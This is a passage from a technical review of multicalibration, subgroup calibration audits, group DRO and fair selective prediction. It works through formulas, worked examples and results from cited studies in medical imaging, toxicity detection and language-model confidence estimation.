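Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration as protection against this kind of hidden error. For a collection $\mathcal G$ of groups, which may overlap, a score $f$ is multicalibrated if

$$P\bigl(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = v,\; X \in g\bigr) = v \quad \text{for every group } g \in \mathcal G \text{ and every score } v$$

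Here $Y$ is 1 if the prediction is right or, when $f$ is a risk score, if the patient is ill. They proved that a score can approximately meet this condition for any collection of large groups, and that the score needs to be only slightly more complex than the description of the groups.

In practice a developer accepts a tolerance $\alpha$. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, use a definition equivalent to

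$$\sum_v P\bigl(f(X)=v,\; X \in g\bigr)\,(v - u_{g,v})^2 \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal G$$

where $u_{g,v}$ is the observed success rate in group $g$ at score $v$. The tolerance is looser for small groups. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the typical gap can reach 4.5 points in a group that makes up half of the cases, but 32 points in a group that makes up 1%.

The algorithm repeats three steps on labelled cases:

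1. For every group and score level, compute the mean residual, which is the observed success rate minus the score.
2. Among the combinations with a residual above the tolerance, take the one with the largest product of its share of all cases and its squared residual.
3. Shift the scores in that combination to the observed success rate, and start again.

The process has to end because every shift lowers the Brier score. Take a set with a share $m$ of the cases, a score of $v$ and a success rate of $u$. Before the shift it adds $m[(v-u)^2 + u(1-u)]$ to the Brier score, and afterwards only $m\,u(1-u)$. The score therefore falls by

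$$m\,(v-u)^2$$

and it cannot fall below zero. If each shift involves at least 1% of the cases and a residual of at least 5 points, the Brier score drops by at least 0.000025 each time. Starting from 0.16, the algorithm needs at most 6,400 rounds. This argument concerns the cases used for the correction. On new cases the Brier score can rise, because the algorithm may start to correct chance differences, so developers usually stop early on the basis of held-out data.

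In the earlier example, all 1,000 cases were scored 0.8, but 82% of group A and 60% of group B were right. The algorithm needs one round here. Group B has a tenth of the cases and a residual of −0.20, so shifting its scores would reduce the Brier score by 0.1 × 0.20², or 0.004. Shifting group A's scores would reduce it by only about 0.0004. The algorithm therefore lowers B's scores to 0.60. With a tolerance of 5 points, it then stops, because A's scores are only 2 points off.

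After that shift, at a threshold of 0.75, the system defers everyone in B to a person and still answers everyone in A, which no single temperature could achieve.

When groups overlap, shifting the estimates for one group also shifts them for some members of others, so the algorithm has to check all the groups again after each round. It corrects only the groups on its list. In the opening example, if the list had only women, men, younger people and older people, the algorithm would find nothing wrong and stop, so the developer would have to add the combinations of sex and age.

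### Measuring the worst group

The six figures of an ordinary audit are hard to read for a thousand overlapping groups. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, reduce them to one number that needs no bins. They sort a group's $n$ cases by score and add up the differences between outcome $R$ and score $S$, one case at a time:

$$C_j = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{j} (R_i - S_i), \qquad D = \max_j C_j - \min_j C_j$$

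with $C_0 = 0$. The result $D$, called the Kuiper metric, is the largest total miscalibration over any range of scores. Suppose the lower half of a group's scores are 10 points too low and the upper half 10 points too high. The signed gap is zero because the errors cancel, but the running total climbs to 0.05 before it returns to zero, so $D$ is about 0.05.

Small groups have large values of $D$ by chance alone, the same problem that makes ECE misleading for them. Guy and colleagues therefore divide by the noise that a perfectly calibrated score would produce, and report the worst group:

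$$M = \max_k \frac{D_k\,\sigma_0}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sqrt{\sum_i S_i(1-S_i)}$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the noise for the whole population. For group B, taking its tied cases together, $D$ is 0.20 and $\sigma$ is 0.04, so the gap is five times the noise. For group A the ratio is 1.7, which chance could easily produce.

A program can generate the groups. It picks a recorded feature at random, splits the people at the median, keeps one half at random and repeats until fewer than ten people remain, saving each group along the way. Guy and colleagues used up to 1,000 such groups to test a model that predicted which of 134,094 Californian households owned a tablet computer. Recalibrating the model with isotonic regression lowered the Kuiper metric for the whole population from 0.057 to 0.004, no more than chance would give, but $M$ fell only from 0.057 to 0.017. At least one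 group was therefore still off by about six times its noise level. Without the division by noise, the worst value was 0.41 before recalibration and 0.53 after, because tiny groups dominated the result.

The weighting makes miscalibration in small groups count for less. B's gap of 20 points contributes only 0.063 to $M$, about the same as a gap of 6 points across the whole population. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that $M$ tends to reflect general miscalibration first, and miscalibration in small groups only once that is repaired. An auditor who cares about particular small groups should also check their $D$ values.

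A significance test answers a narrower question, whether any miscalibrated group exists at all. Feng and colleagues published one in 2023 that does not need a list of groups. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, applied it to programs that detect melanoma. The test splits the data in two. On one part, several "residual models" learn to predict where the true risk differs from the program's estimate. On the other part, which has $n_2$ cases, the auditor checks whether those predictions hold up:

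$$T = \max_k \frac{1}{n_2}\sum_i \bigl(Y_i - \hat p_\delta(x_i)\bigr)\,\hat g_k(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\{\hat g_k(x_i) > 0\}$$

Here $\hat p_\delta$ is the program's risk estimate plus a tolerance $\delta$, and $\hat g_k$ is the excess risk predicted by residual model $k$. On fresh cases, the products tend to cancel if the residual models learned only noise, but add up if they found a real group. The auditor compares $T$ with values simulated for a perfectly calibrated program, then runs the test in the opposite direction to check for risk estimates that are too high. Shuffling one feature at a time then shows which features the result depends on.

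Dominique and colleagues tested ADAE, the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition, on 10,982 images from that competition and 603 from a New York cancer centre. They also tested two of its component networks. All 12 tests rejected perfect calibration, and in 11 of them age was the most important feature apart from the risk estimate. On the competition images, ADAE overestimated risk more than it underestimated it.

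Every test used a tolerance of zero, so the rejections do not show that the errors were large enough to matter to a patient. The test also identifies features without giving the size of any affected group or its gap, so an auditor still has to measure both. Skin tone did not emerge as an important factor, but only 22 of the 603 images came from people with the fourth of the six standard skin types, and none came from people with the two darkest. According to the paper's discussion, ADAE ranked risk significantly worse for the lightest skin type than for the next lightest, but the paper's own tests do not support this.

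### Discovering groups that nobody recorded

Many datasets lack the attributes an audit needs. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States. Fewer than 4% of the devices came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% came with results by age. The paper tests whether a clustering program can find the groups that matter from the images alone.

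The model under test looked for an enlarged heart in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. The program combined the model's prediction for each image with features from CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions, then grouped similar images. Bissoto and colleagues formed the groups on one set of patients' images and measured them on another. This avoids the bias that comes from searching for a group on which the model performs badly and judging it on the same cases.

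The program found 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 images. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across them, compared with 80% to 94% across 17 groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, race and other illnesses. The share of enlarged hearts that the model detected ranged from 10% to 98% across the program's groups, compared with 39% to 60% across the 17 others.

Part of this spread arises because the method clusters images using the model's own predictions. In the group with the lowest accuracy, 61%, the model detected 98% of enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of normal ones. Any group of images with high scores will show that pattern. This group was also the only one whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other images. The 61% accuracy is still useful to an operator, since it means that the model's positive answers in this group are often wrong.

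The researchers compared each group's recorded attributes with those of all other images to find out what the images in the group had in common. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices mattered most. In one poorly served group, many images showed pacemakers. Other groups had no evident explanation, including two with similar profiles whose detection rates differed by 24 points. To test the program, the researchers added two artificial marks to a copy of the data, and the program separated all four combinations of the marks.

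These groups suit deferral because the system can assign a new image to one before anybody knows the diagnosis, which it could not do with groups such as "fluid but no device". In one group, associated with men of high body weight, the model detected about 10% of enlarged hearts, though this estimate is rough, with an interval from about 0% to 20%. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients in this group to a specialist.

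The groups a search finds also depend on the tool it uses. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, the accuracy gaps were similar but the groups were different. Four were now linked to lung disease, and a new group of older patients appeared, in which the model detected 17% of enlarged hearts. A badly served group may therefore exist even if a search finds none. The study measured accuracy, not confidence, so an auditor would still need to compute calibration and error ranking within the groups.

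### Optimal deferral within each group

Correcting scores for many groups also brings a guarantee about deferral, under strong assumptions. Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, start from a weaker property than multicalibration. A predicted probability $h$ is multiaccurate if its average error is close to zero in every group, over all scores together:

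$$\bigl|E[g(X)(Y - h(X))]\bigr| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } g$$

where $g(X)$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others. The score must also be calibrated over the whole population, but not within each group.

Their rule answers "yes" when $h$ is at least $1-\epsilon$, answers "no" when it is at most $\epsilon$, and defers everything in between. They compare it with the best rule for each group from a class of simple rules chosen in advance, such as small decision trees. Each rule in the comparison combines one classifier that never says "yes" wrongly with one that never says "no" wrongly, and answers only when the two agree. For every listed group, they prove that

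$$P(\text{in } g \text{ and deferred}) \le P(\text{in } g \text{ and deferred by the best rule for } g) + \epsilon$$

and that errors among the answered cases make up at most about $\epsilon$ of the population. One score thus does nearly as well in every group as a rule designed for that group.

The proof starts with the part of a group where the best rule says "yes". Every true answer there is "yes", because that rule never says "yes" wrongly. If $h$ is multiaccurate on this part with a tolerance of $\epsilon^2/8$, the average of $1-h$ over the population, counting only cases in this part, is at most $\epsilon^2/8$. Cases there with $h$ below $1-\epsilon$ have $1-h$ above $\epsilon$, so they make up at most $\epsilon/8$ of the population. The rule based on $h$ therefore answers nearly all the cases where the best rule says "yes". The same argument covers "no", and overall calibration keeps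 the answers accurate.

This guarantee is limited in practice because it compares the system only with rules that never make mistakes. If the outcome is partly random everywhere, as with many illnesses, the only such rule defers everybody, and the guarantee becomes empty. The slack $\epsilon$ is also a share of the whole population, so with $\epsilon = 0.05$ the system could defer every member of a group that makes up 2% of cases. Keeping the excess deferrals within a tenth of that group requires $\epsilon = 0.002$ and a multiaccuracy tolerance of 0.0000005, far smaller than ordinary datasets can verify. The limit on errors also applies to the whole population, so most of the errors can still fall in one small group.

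The score must be multiaccurate for every combination of a listed group and a comparison rule, which is harder to learn than multiaccuracy for the groups alone. Casacuberta and Kanade also cover Chow's setting, where each review carries a fixed penalty, but there the guarantee needs full multicalibration and applies to the whole population. They tested this setting on 10,000 synthetic cases. With a review penalty of 0.1, their system answered 22% of cases with a total penalty of 0.088 per case, while a small decision tree trained for that review penalty answered 2% with a total of 0.098.

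### When the correction helps in practice

The largest independent test found that many models do not need the correction. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five collections of tabular data, such as income and credit records, and 1,700 times on text and images. For each dataset, they listed 10 to 20 overlapping groups and measured the worst group's calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

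On the tabular data, the correction usually made little difference to calibration in the worst group for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. Models with poor overall calibration, such as naive Bayes, improved by 0.05 or more, but isotonic regression often achieved nearly the same without using the groups. Random variation may hide some real gains, because the smallest groups had 0.5% of the data (about 50 people in the smallest dataset), and the worst of many small groups will have a sizeable error by chance.

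Results were better for images and text. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six combinations of model and dataset, for instance from 0.07 to 0.02 for a network that looks for tumours in tissue images. Two other cases show how much the choice of method matters:

| Worst group's calibration error | No correction | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
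| Toxic comments (DistilBERT) | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews (ResNet-56) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

Isotonic regression applies the same correction to every group, yet it worked best on the comments, perhaps because the groups shared most of the error there. On the reviews, the groups needed different corrections, and multicalibration worked best. It also lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%, partly because the labelled cases set aside for the correction could not be used for training. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking the worst group, which takes little work.

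Engineers at Meta report more consistent gains from a later method, described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). They argue that companies rarely use multicalibration because engineers struggle to define the groups. MCGrad takes a list of features instead. In each round, it fits decision trees that predict the remaining error from the features and the current score, and the trees define the groups. It stops when the loss on held-out cases no longer falls, and keeps the original scores if the first round does not help.

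In live tests, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a simple recalibration that ignores groups, on 24 of 27 Meta models. It also improved ECE for 86% of more than 120 other models. These figures come from the method's developers. They show that the correction need not harm a model's overall performance, but they don't measure how much the worst group gained.

A model's overall accuracy does not show whether it needs the correction. In the simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), a random forest often predicted better than a linear model but had larger average errors within groups defined by sex and ethnicity. Fitting a linear model that includes group membership among its inputs forces the average error in each of those groups to zero on the training data, while fitting a random forest does not. When Ye and Li removed group membership from the inputs, the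 linear model's group errors grew too. They also found that correcting for too many rounds raised the overall prediction error, which is a reason to stop early.

### Reliability scores for language models

Groups can also help find a language model's errors when nobody needs a guarantee for those groups. Fedorova and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, questions from four collections and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They then corrected the estimates for groups based on the question's topic and groups based on a property of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed doubt or weighed several answers. Another language model labelled these properties.

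Correcting confidence by topic alone left errors that cancelled out within a topic. Among answers about computer security with a corrected confidence of 70–80%, average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But accuracy was only 50% for answers whose written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 91% for the rest. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups, so a confidence threshold could not have separated them.

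The table gives the Brier score on new questions, where lower is better.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Ordinary calibration, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary calibration accounted for 65% to 86% of the total improvement. Adding reasoning to topics lowered the score by a further 4.5% to 15%, while calibration within topics stayed about as good. Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can help only if they reveal errors that the existing groups do not, so a longer list of groups is not automatically better.

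The method can work even if the written reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer, as long as the labels correlate with errors. It needs labelled answers to the kind of questions the model will face. Each corrected score worked best on the collection used to fit it. The main tests cover one small model, so the size of the gain for current large models is unknown.

### Data, computation and the choice of groups

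Rich collections of groups demand a lot of data. Okoroafor measures the multicalibration error $\epsilon$ by adding up the gaps over all score levels, weighted by their share of cases, and taking the worst group. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of labelled cases needed to guarantee that error for any population is

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^3} + \frac{d}{\epsilon^2} \ \text{ if the program can go through all the groups,} \qquad \frac{d}{\epsilon^3} \ \text{ if it cannot,}$$

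where $d$ is the VC dimension of the collection. A program that cannot list the groups instead relies on a search routine that returns the group with the largest weighted error. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $d = 20$, the two figures are 16,000 and 160,000. Okoroafor proves that the higher figure is unavoidable for programs of this kind when $d$ is at least about $1/\epsilon$, so they pay for faster computation with more data.

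Small groups make this much worse. A group with 2% of the cases adds at most 0.02 to the error even if its scores are completely wrong, so keeping its average gap below 5 points requires $\epsilon = 0.001$, for which $1/\epsilon^3$ is a billion. These are worst-case figures, but Hansen and colleagues got real improvements with far less data. A developer can also collect extra cases from a small group that is known in advance.

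Checking whether an existing model is multicalibrated can be harder than learning a multicalibrated one. Okoroafor proves, under a standard assumption in computer science, that for some rich collections of groups no efficient program can approximate a given model's multicalibration error, although an efficient program can learn a multicalibrated model. A regulator with a short list of groups does not face this problem, because it can check them one by one.

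Hansen and colleagues point out that no imperfect model can be calibrated on every possible group, because the cases it gets wrong always form a group on which it is miscalibrated. The developer therefore has to decide which groups matter, and the system must be able to identify them from its inputs.

Calibrating the score within a group also doesn't make it informative there, since everyone in group B now has the same confidence of 0.60. Dividing B into smaller groups with different success rates would help, and with one group per person, the score would equal each person's true probability. But every division leaves fewer cases for estimating each rate. With 100 cases, B's rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and with 25 cases it would be 19.

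## Training methods and thresholds meant to close the gaps

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence scores but leaves most of its predictions unchanged, so a group with many errors usually still has many afterward. A developer can instead retrain the model to do better on its weakest group, or give each group its own confidence threshold. The best-known retraining method is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which made deferral help nearly every group in one study but stopped deferral from working in another.

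### How group DRO works

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which small groups count for little. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; E\bigl[\ell(\theta; X, Y) \mid g\bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ for its loss on a case. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) worked out how to use it with large neural networks. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It takes an example from a group, multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that example, adjusting more when the group's weight is higher. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With $\eta = 0.1$, one update for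 each group moves the weights to 0.475 and 0.525.

If the network fits its training data perfectly, the loss is close to zero in every group, which leaves the method almost no difference between groups to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop training early or penalise large parameters heavily. The table gives the worst group's accuracy on new cases for three of the datasets with spurious cues.

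| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower with early-stopped group DRO than with ordinary training. Early stopping without group DRO cut the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds to 6.7%.

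Reweighting, a simpler method, gives rarer groups larger fixed weights. In a comparison with more tuning, it came within 3 to 6 points of group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy was only 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% for ordinary training. The reweighted model seemed to fit the rare group's training examples very closely at the expense of the other groups.

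### Deferral after group DRO

Jones and colleagues retrained their networks with group DRO, which made accuracy much more similar across groups when the system answered every case. As the system answered fewer cases, the worst group's accuracy rose on all five datasets, about as fast as in the group-agnostic reference, which distributes right and wrong answers without regard to group. There were small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO had also made the worst group's margins similar to the other groups', so one threshold now suited all groups.

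A few groups did not follow the pattern. Accuracy fell in two MultiNLI groups when the system answered about 20% of all cases, but it was then answering less than 1% of the cases in those groups. Jones and colleagues read the 20 most confident examples from these groups and found that 17 had the wrong label. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, accuracy rose only slowly in two groups. Disputed labels may explain this too, because the exception disappeared when the researchers removed comments that only 50–60% of annotators had called toxic.

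### A toxicity study in which deferral failed

Surana got a different result with comments from the same source in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (May 2026). Surana trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments in three ways: ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO. Of the 20,000 test comments, 18,217 didn't mention an identity, such as a religion or gender.

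With ordinary training, ECE was only 0.013 overall but higher in all eight identity groups. The table also gives a rough upper estimate of the ECE each group would show by chance if the ordinary model were perfectly calibrated, based on the model's accuracy in that group and the study's 15 bins.

| Comments mentioning | Number | ECE, ordinary | ECE from chance alone | ECE, reweighted | ECE, group DRO |
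|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | 18,217 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| White people | 276 | 0.087 | 0.08 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| Black people | 146 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.255 | 0.145 |
| Muslims | 247 | 0.071 | 0.07 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | 0.096 | 0.11 | 0.178 | 0.114 |
| Jews | 83 | 0.144 | 0.12 | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| Christians | 474 | 0.042 | 0.04 | 0.074 | 0.110 |
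| Women | 566 | 0.039 | 0.04 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| Men | 506 | 0.043 | 0.04 | 0.110 | 0.128 |

Surana concludes that the ordinary model is significantly miscalibrated for every identity group, but chance could account for most of these ECE values because ECE is biased upwards in small groups. Surana's confidence intervals come from resampling the comments, which does not remove the bias. The harm from reweighting is much clearer, since it raised ECE to more than twice what chance could explain for comments that mention white or Black people. Group DRO made ECE similar across groups, but only by making it worse for nearly all comments.

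Surana then let each model defer its least confident predictions. With ordinary training, overall error fell from 5.35% to 0.75% when the model answered 70% of the comments. The other columns show how many percentage points higher each group's error was than the error for comments with no identity.

| Answer rate | Overall error | White people | Muslims | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
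| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Deferral nearly closed the gap for women and men. For comments mentioning white people, it roughly halved the error, from about 24% to 12%, while overall error fell to a seventh of its earlier level. The model was confident in its remaining errors. For example, it gave a high toxicity score to a comment that only compared how often police shoot white and Black people. Disputed labels may again explain some of these errors, since one of the five comments that Surana lists as wrongly flagged calls people "scum". If the model answered 70% of the comments mentioning white people, the 12% figure is based on about 23 errors in 193 comments and has a margin of error of about 5 points.

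After reweighting, deferral still reduced errors, but less steeply. After group DRO, the error rate rose as the model deferred more comments.

The study has one author and tests one small model, and some of its figures conflict. Surana states that each comment counts in only one group, but the eight groups add up to 2,427 comments and only 1,783 comments mention any identity. According to the text, the error for comments mentioning white people is at least 14% at every answer rate, but the table implies about 12% at the lowest rate. The overall ECE under group DRO is 0.118 in one place and 0.134 in another. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with the group results, because an overall ECE cannot exceed the weighted average of the groups' ECEs, which is about 0.12. Surana concludes by recommending reweighting partly for "better calibration", although reweighting produced the widest calibration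 gaps.

### What could explain the conflict

Deferral can work with a badly calibrated score if the score still tends to be lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Group DRO's high ECE, which Surana blames for the failure of deferral, is therefore not enough to explain it. The rising error rate indicates that confidence no longer tracked correctness.

The training may be responsible. Jones and colleagues penalised large parameters and kept the version of the model with the best accuracy in the worst group, which came after the first of three passes through the data. Surana reports neither step. In Surana's training, 83% of the group weight stayed on comments that mention no identity, so the training may not have focused on the weakest groups. Both group DRO and reweighting also gave some harmless comments a toxicity score above 0.99, which ordinary training never did. Such extreme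 scores are a typical sign that a model has fitted a few rare examples too closely.

A shift in the toxicity scores could also make deferral unreliable. Only 8% of the comments are toxic, but group DRO can give them far more than 8% of the training weight. If toxic and harmless comments had equal weight, the model would overstate the odds of toxicity by a factor of 92/8, or 11.5. Comments with a true 5.5% chance of being toxic would score 0.40, so the system would call them harmless with 60% confidence and be right 94.5% of the time. Comments with a true 44% chance would score 0.90, so the system would call them toxic with 90% confidence and be right 44% of the time. Deferring the least confident answers first would therefore remove the more accurate group before the less accurate one.

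This fits two of Surana's results. Group DRO raised the toxicity scores of most harmless comments, and temperature scaling did not help, as expected, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Recalibrating the toxicity score before computing confidence might restore deferral, but Surana did not try it. The shift cannot be the whole explanation, because Jones and colleagues also used groups that depended on toxicity.

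The two studies also covered different groups. Jones and colleagues only distinguished comments that mention Christianity from the rest, so their success on CivilComments is not evidence about comments that mention white or Black people.

*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2021) supports the 2020 result. It tested group DRO on the same collection of comments, also with groups based on Christianity. Accuracy averaged over all answer rates was 94.4%, compared with 88.8% for ordinary training, which would be unlikely if deferral had stopped working. On balance, the evidence suggests that well-tuned group DRO helps deferral, but a developer has to check each group's error rate at several thresholds after retraining.

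### Training for reliable deferral

Group DRO equalises losses when the model answers everything and improves deferral only as a side effect. Lee and colleagues instead built deferral into the aim of training. They require that once the network has computed its internal features $\Phi(X)$, knowing a person's group $D$ adds nothing to the prediction:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \Phi(X), D=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \Phi(X), D=b) \quad \text{for all groups } a \text{ and } b$$

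This condition is called sufficiency. When it holds, a single score can be calibrated within every group, and Lee and colleagues prove that accuracy then never falls in any group as the threshold rises. A higher threshold removes the cases with the lowest scores. When scores are calibrated, those cases are also the least accurate, so the average accuracy of the rest cannot drop. The same holds for precision, the share of positive predictions that are right.

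The theorem does not help with groups defined by the correct answer, such as patients who have fluid around the lung but no device. Everyone in that group has fluid, so a risk score is calibrated there only if it gives every patient a 100% risk.

To approach sufficiency, the method trains a small classifier for each group on the shared features and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} \Bigl[\log q_{d_i}(y_i) - \log q_{\tilde d_i}(y_i)\Bigr]$$

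Here $q_{d_i}(y_i)$ is the probability that the classifier for case $i$'s own group gives to the correct answer, $q_{\tilde d_i}(y_i)$ is the probability given by the classifier for a randomly drawn group, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the groups need different classifiers, the classifier for a case's own group does better on average and the penalty is positive. The penalty shrinks as the network learns features that predict the answer in the same way in every group.

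The table compares the methods. The first figure in each cell is accuracy averaged over all answer rates, and the second is the average gap in precision between two groups, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, by sex) | 93.1%; 22.0 | 91.1%; 11.6 | 88.7%; 2.1 |
| CelebA (hair colour, by gender) | 85.2%; 9.4 | 96.5%; 1.8 | 97.5%; 1.3 |
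| Civil Comments (toxicity, by mention of Christianity) | 88.8%; 2.6 | 94.4%; 1.3 | 94.3%; 1.0 |
| CheXpert-device (fluid, by support device) | 92.9%; 6.4 | 93.3%; 8.0 | 93.4%; 3.1 |

Sufficiency gave the smallest precision gap on all four datasets. The largest improvement was on Adult, but it lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The researchers had also deliberately unbalanced that data by keeping only 50 high earners of one sex. Precision also doesn't count missed cases. On the X-rays, a model could have equal precision in both groups and still miss most patients with fluid but no device, the group that Jones and colleagues were most concerned about.

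*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the idea to predictions of a quantity, such as a patient's medical costs. It requires that the average squared error fall in every group as the system answers fewer cases, a condition it calls monotonic selective risk. Suppose the system predicts $f$, its estimate of the average outcome for people with features $\Phi$, and defers the cases with the largest estimated variance. The expected squared error in group $d$ is

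$$E\bigl[(Y-f)^2 \mid \Phi, d\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \Phi, d) + \bigl(E[Y \mid \Phi, d] - f\bigr)^2$$

If the mean and variance given $\Phi$ are the same in every group, the last term is zero and the variance equals the expected error for everyone. Deferring the cases with the highest variance then lowers the error in each group. The method therefore needs only the mean and variance to match, not full sufficiency. If the model underestimates one group's costs, the last term is positive, and a variance estimated from the whole population does not include it.

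On 1,000 insurance records, an ordinary network's error rose for both men and women as it answered fewer cases, while the error of a network trained to match the means and variances tended to fall for both. A second test involved predicting violent crime in 1,994 American communities, grouped by whether at least 20% of residents were Black. In the communities with more Black residents, training for sufficiency reduced the error, averaged over all answer rates, from 0.0345 to 0.0296. The error in the other communities was only 0.0045, so errors can fall in every group and still be more than six times as large in one of them.

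### The price of separate thresholds

An operator who can't retrain a model can still set a stricter threshold for a group with more errors. Suppose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 2 in a stronger group and 1 in a weaker one. If the system answers everything, it is right 97.7% of the time in the stronger group and 84.1% in the weaker one. The table shows how the weaker group's accuracy rises with its threshold.

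| Threshold for the weaker group | Accuracy among answered | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 91.2% | 76% |
| 1 | 95.6% | 52% |
| 1.41 | 97.7% | 35% |

To match the stronger group's accuracy, the system has to defer about 65% of the weaker group's cases. No threshold helps a group whose accuracy falls as the threshold rises, like the earlier minority group with a mean margin of −0.5. The operator can defer all of that group's cases, but if the system chooses between two answers and can recognise the group, the operator can do better by reversing the system's predictions for it.

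In practice the system often has to withhold even more answers, because the operator has to estimate each threshold from few cases. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tested thresholds meant to guarantee a maximum error rate. When the researchers deliberately changed the data, the error rate exceeded the limit in 11–30% of runs. Setting the threshold by the most difficult group reduced that share to 0–7%. But the average answer rate fell from 62% to 2% with an error limit of 10%, and from 90% to 28% with a limit of 20%. Each group had 200 calibration cases. To certify the 20% limit, the method needed every group to have about 39 confident predictions in a row without a mistake.

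The loss was smaller in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), which grouped science questions by difficulty. Setting a separate threshold for each group eliminated violations of the error limit, which had occurred 9–11% of the time, but lowered the answer rate by 22 to 37 percentage points.

### What to equalise

Separate thresholds can serve different aims. The next table uses the same two groups and assumes that reviewers err on 10% of deferred cases in both. Each cell gives the stronger group first.

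| Aim | Answer rate | Error among answered | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selective error | 100%, 35% | 2.3%, 2.3% | 2.3%, 7.3% |
| Equal answer rate | 80%, 80% | 0.1%, 9.8% | 2.1%, 9.9% |
| Lowest final error in each group | 93%, 48% | 0.6%, 3.7% | 1.2%, 7.0% |

Equal selective error makes an automatic answer equally trustworthy for every group. This matters most when nobody checks the answers, as when a program signs off X-rays by itself. But the group for which the model is less accurate has to wait for a human reviewer much more often, and its final error is still higher because reviewers make mistakes too.

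Equal answer rates spread delays across groups, make reviewers' workload predictable, and prevent a system from routinely deferring minorities' cases. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, point out that confidence thresholds defer small groups most, because there is less evidence about them. If none of 3 similar people in the data has a condition, a standard estimate of the risk is 1 in 5. If none of 100 has it, the estimate is about 1 in 100. A threshold of 90% confidence therefore defers only the small group. In one income dataset, 37% of non-white people but only 9% of white people belonged to sets of 25 or fewer people with identical recorded features. O'Neill and Costello propose using evidence from broader groups for people in small sets, and deferring only when the data rule out both answers, for instance when exactly half of 100 people with identical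 features have the condition.

Equal answer rates are also the easiest goal to implement. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) lets the operator choose an answer rate for each group and shows that the most accurate rule uses a separate threshold for each. It also requires the system to give positive answers equally often in each group. Both requirements concern the model's output, so the operator can set the thresholds with unlabelled cases, which are much easier to collect for a small group. The drawback is the 9.8% error rate in the table.

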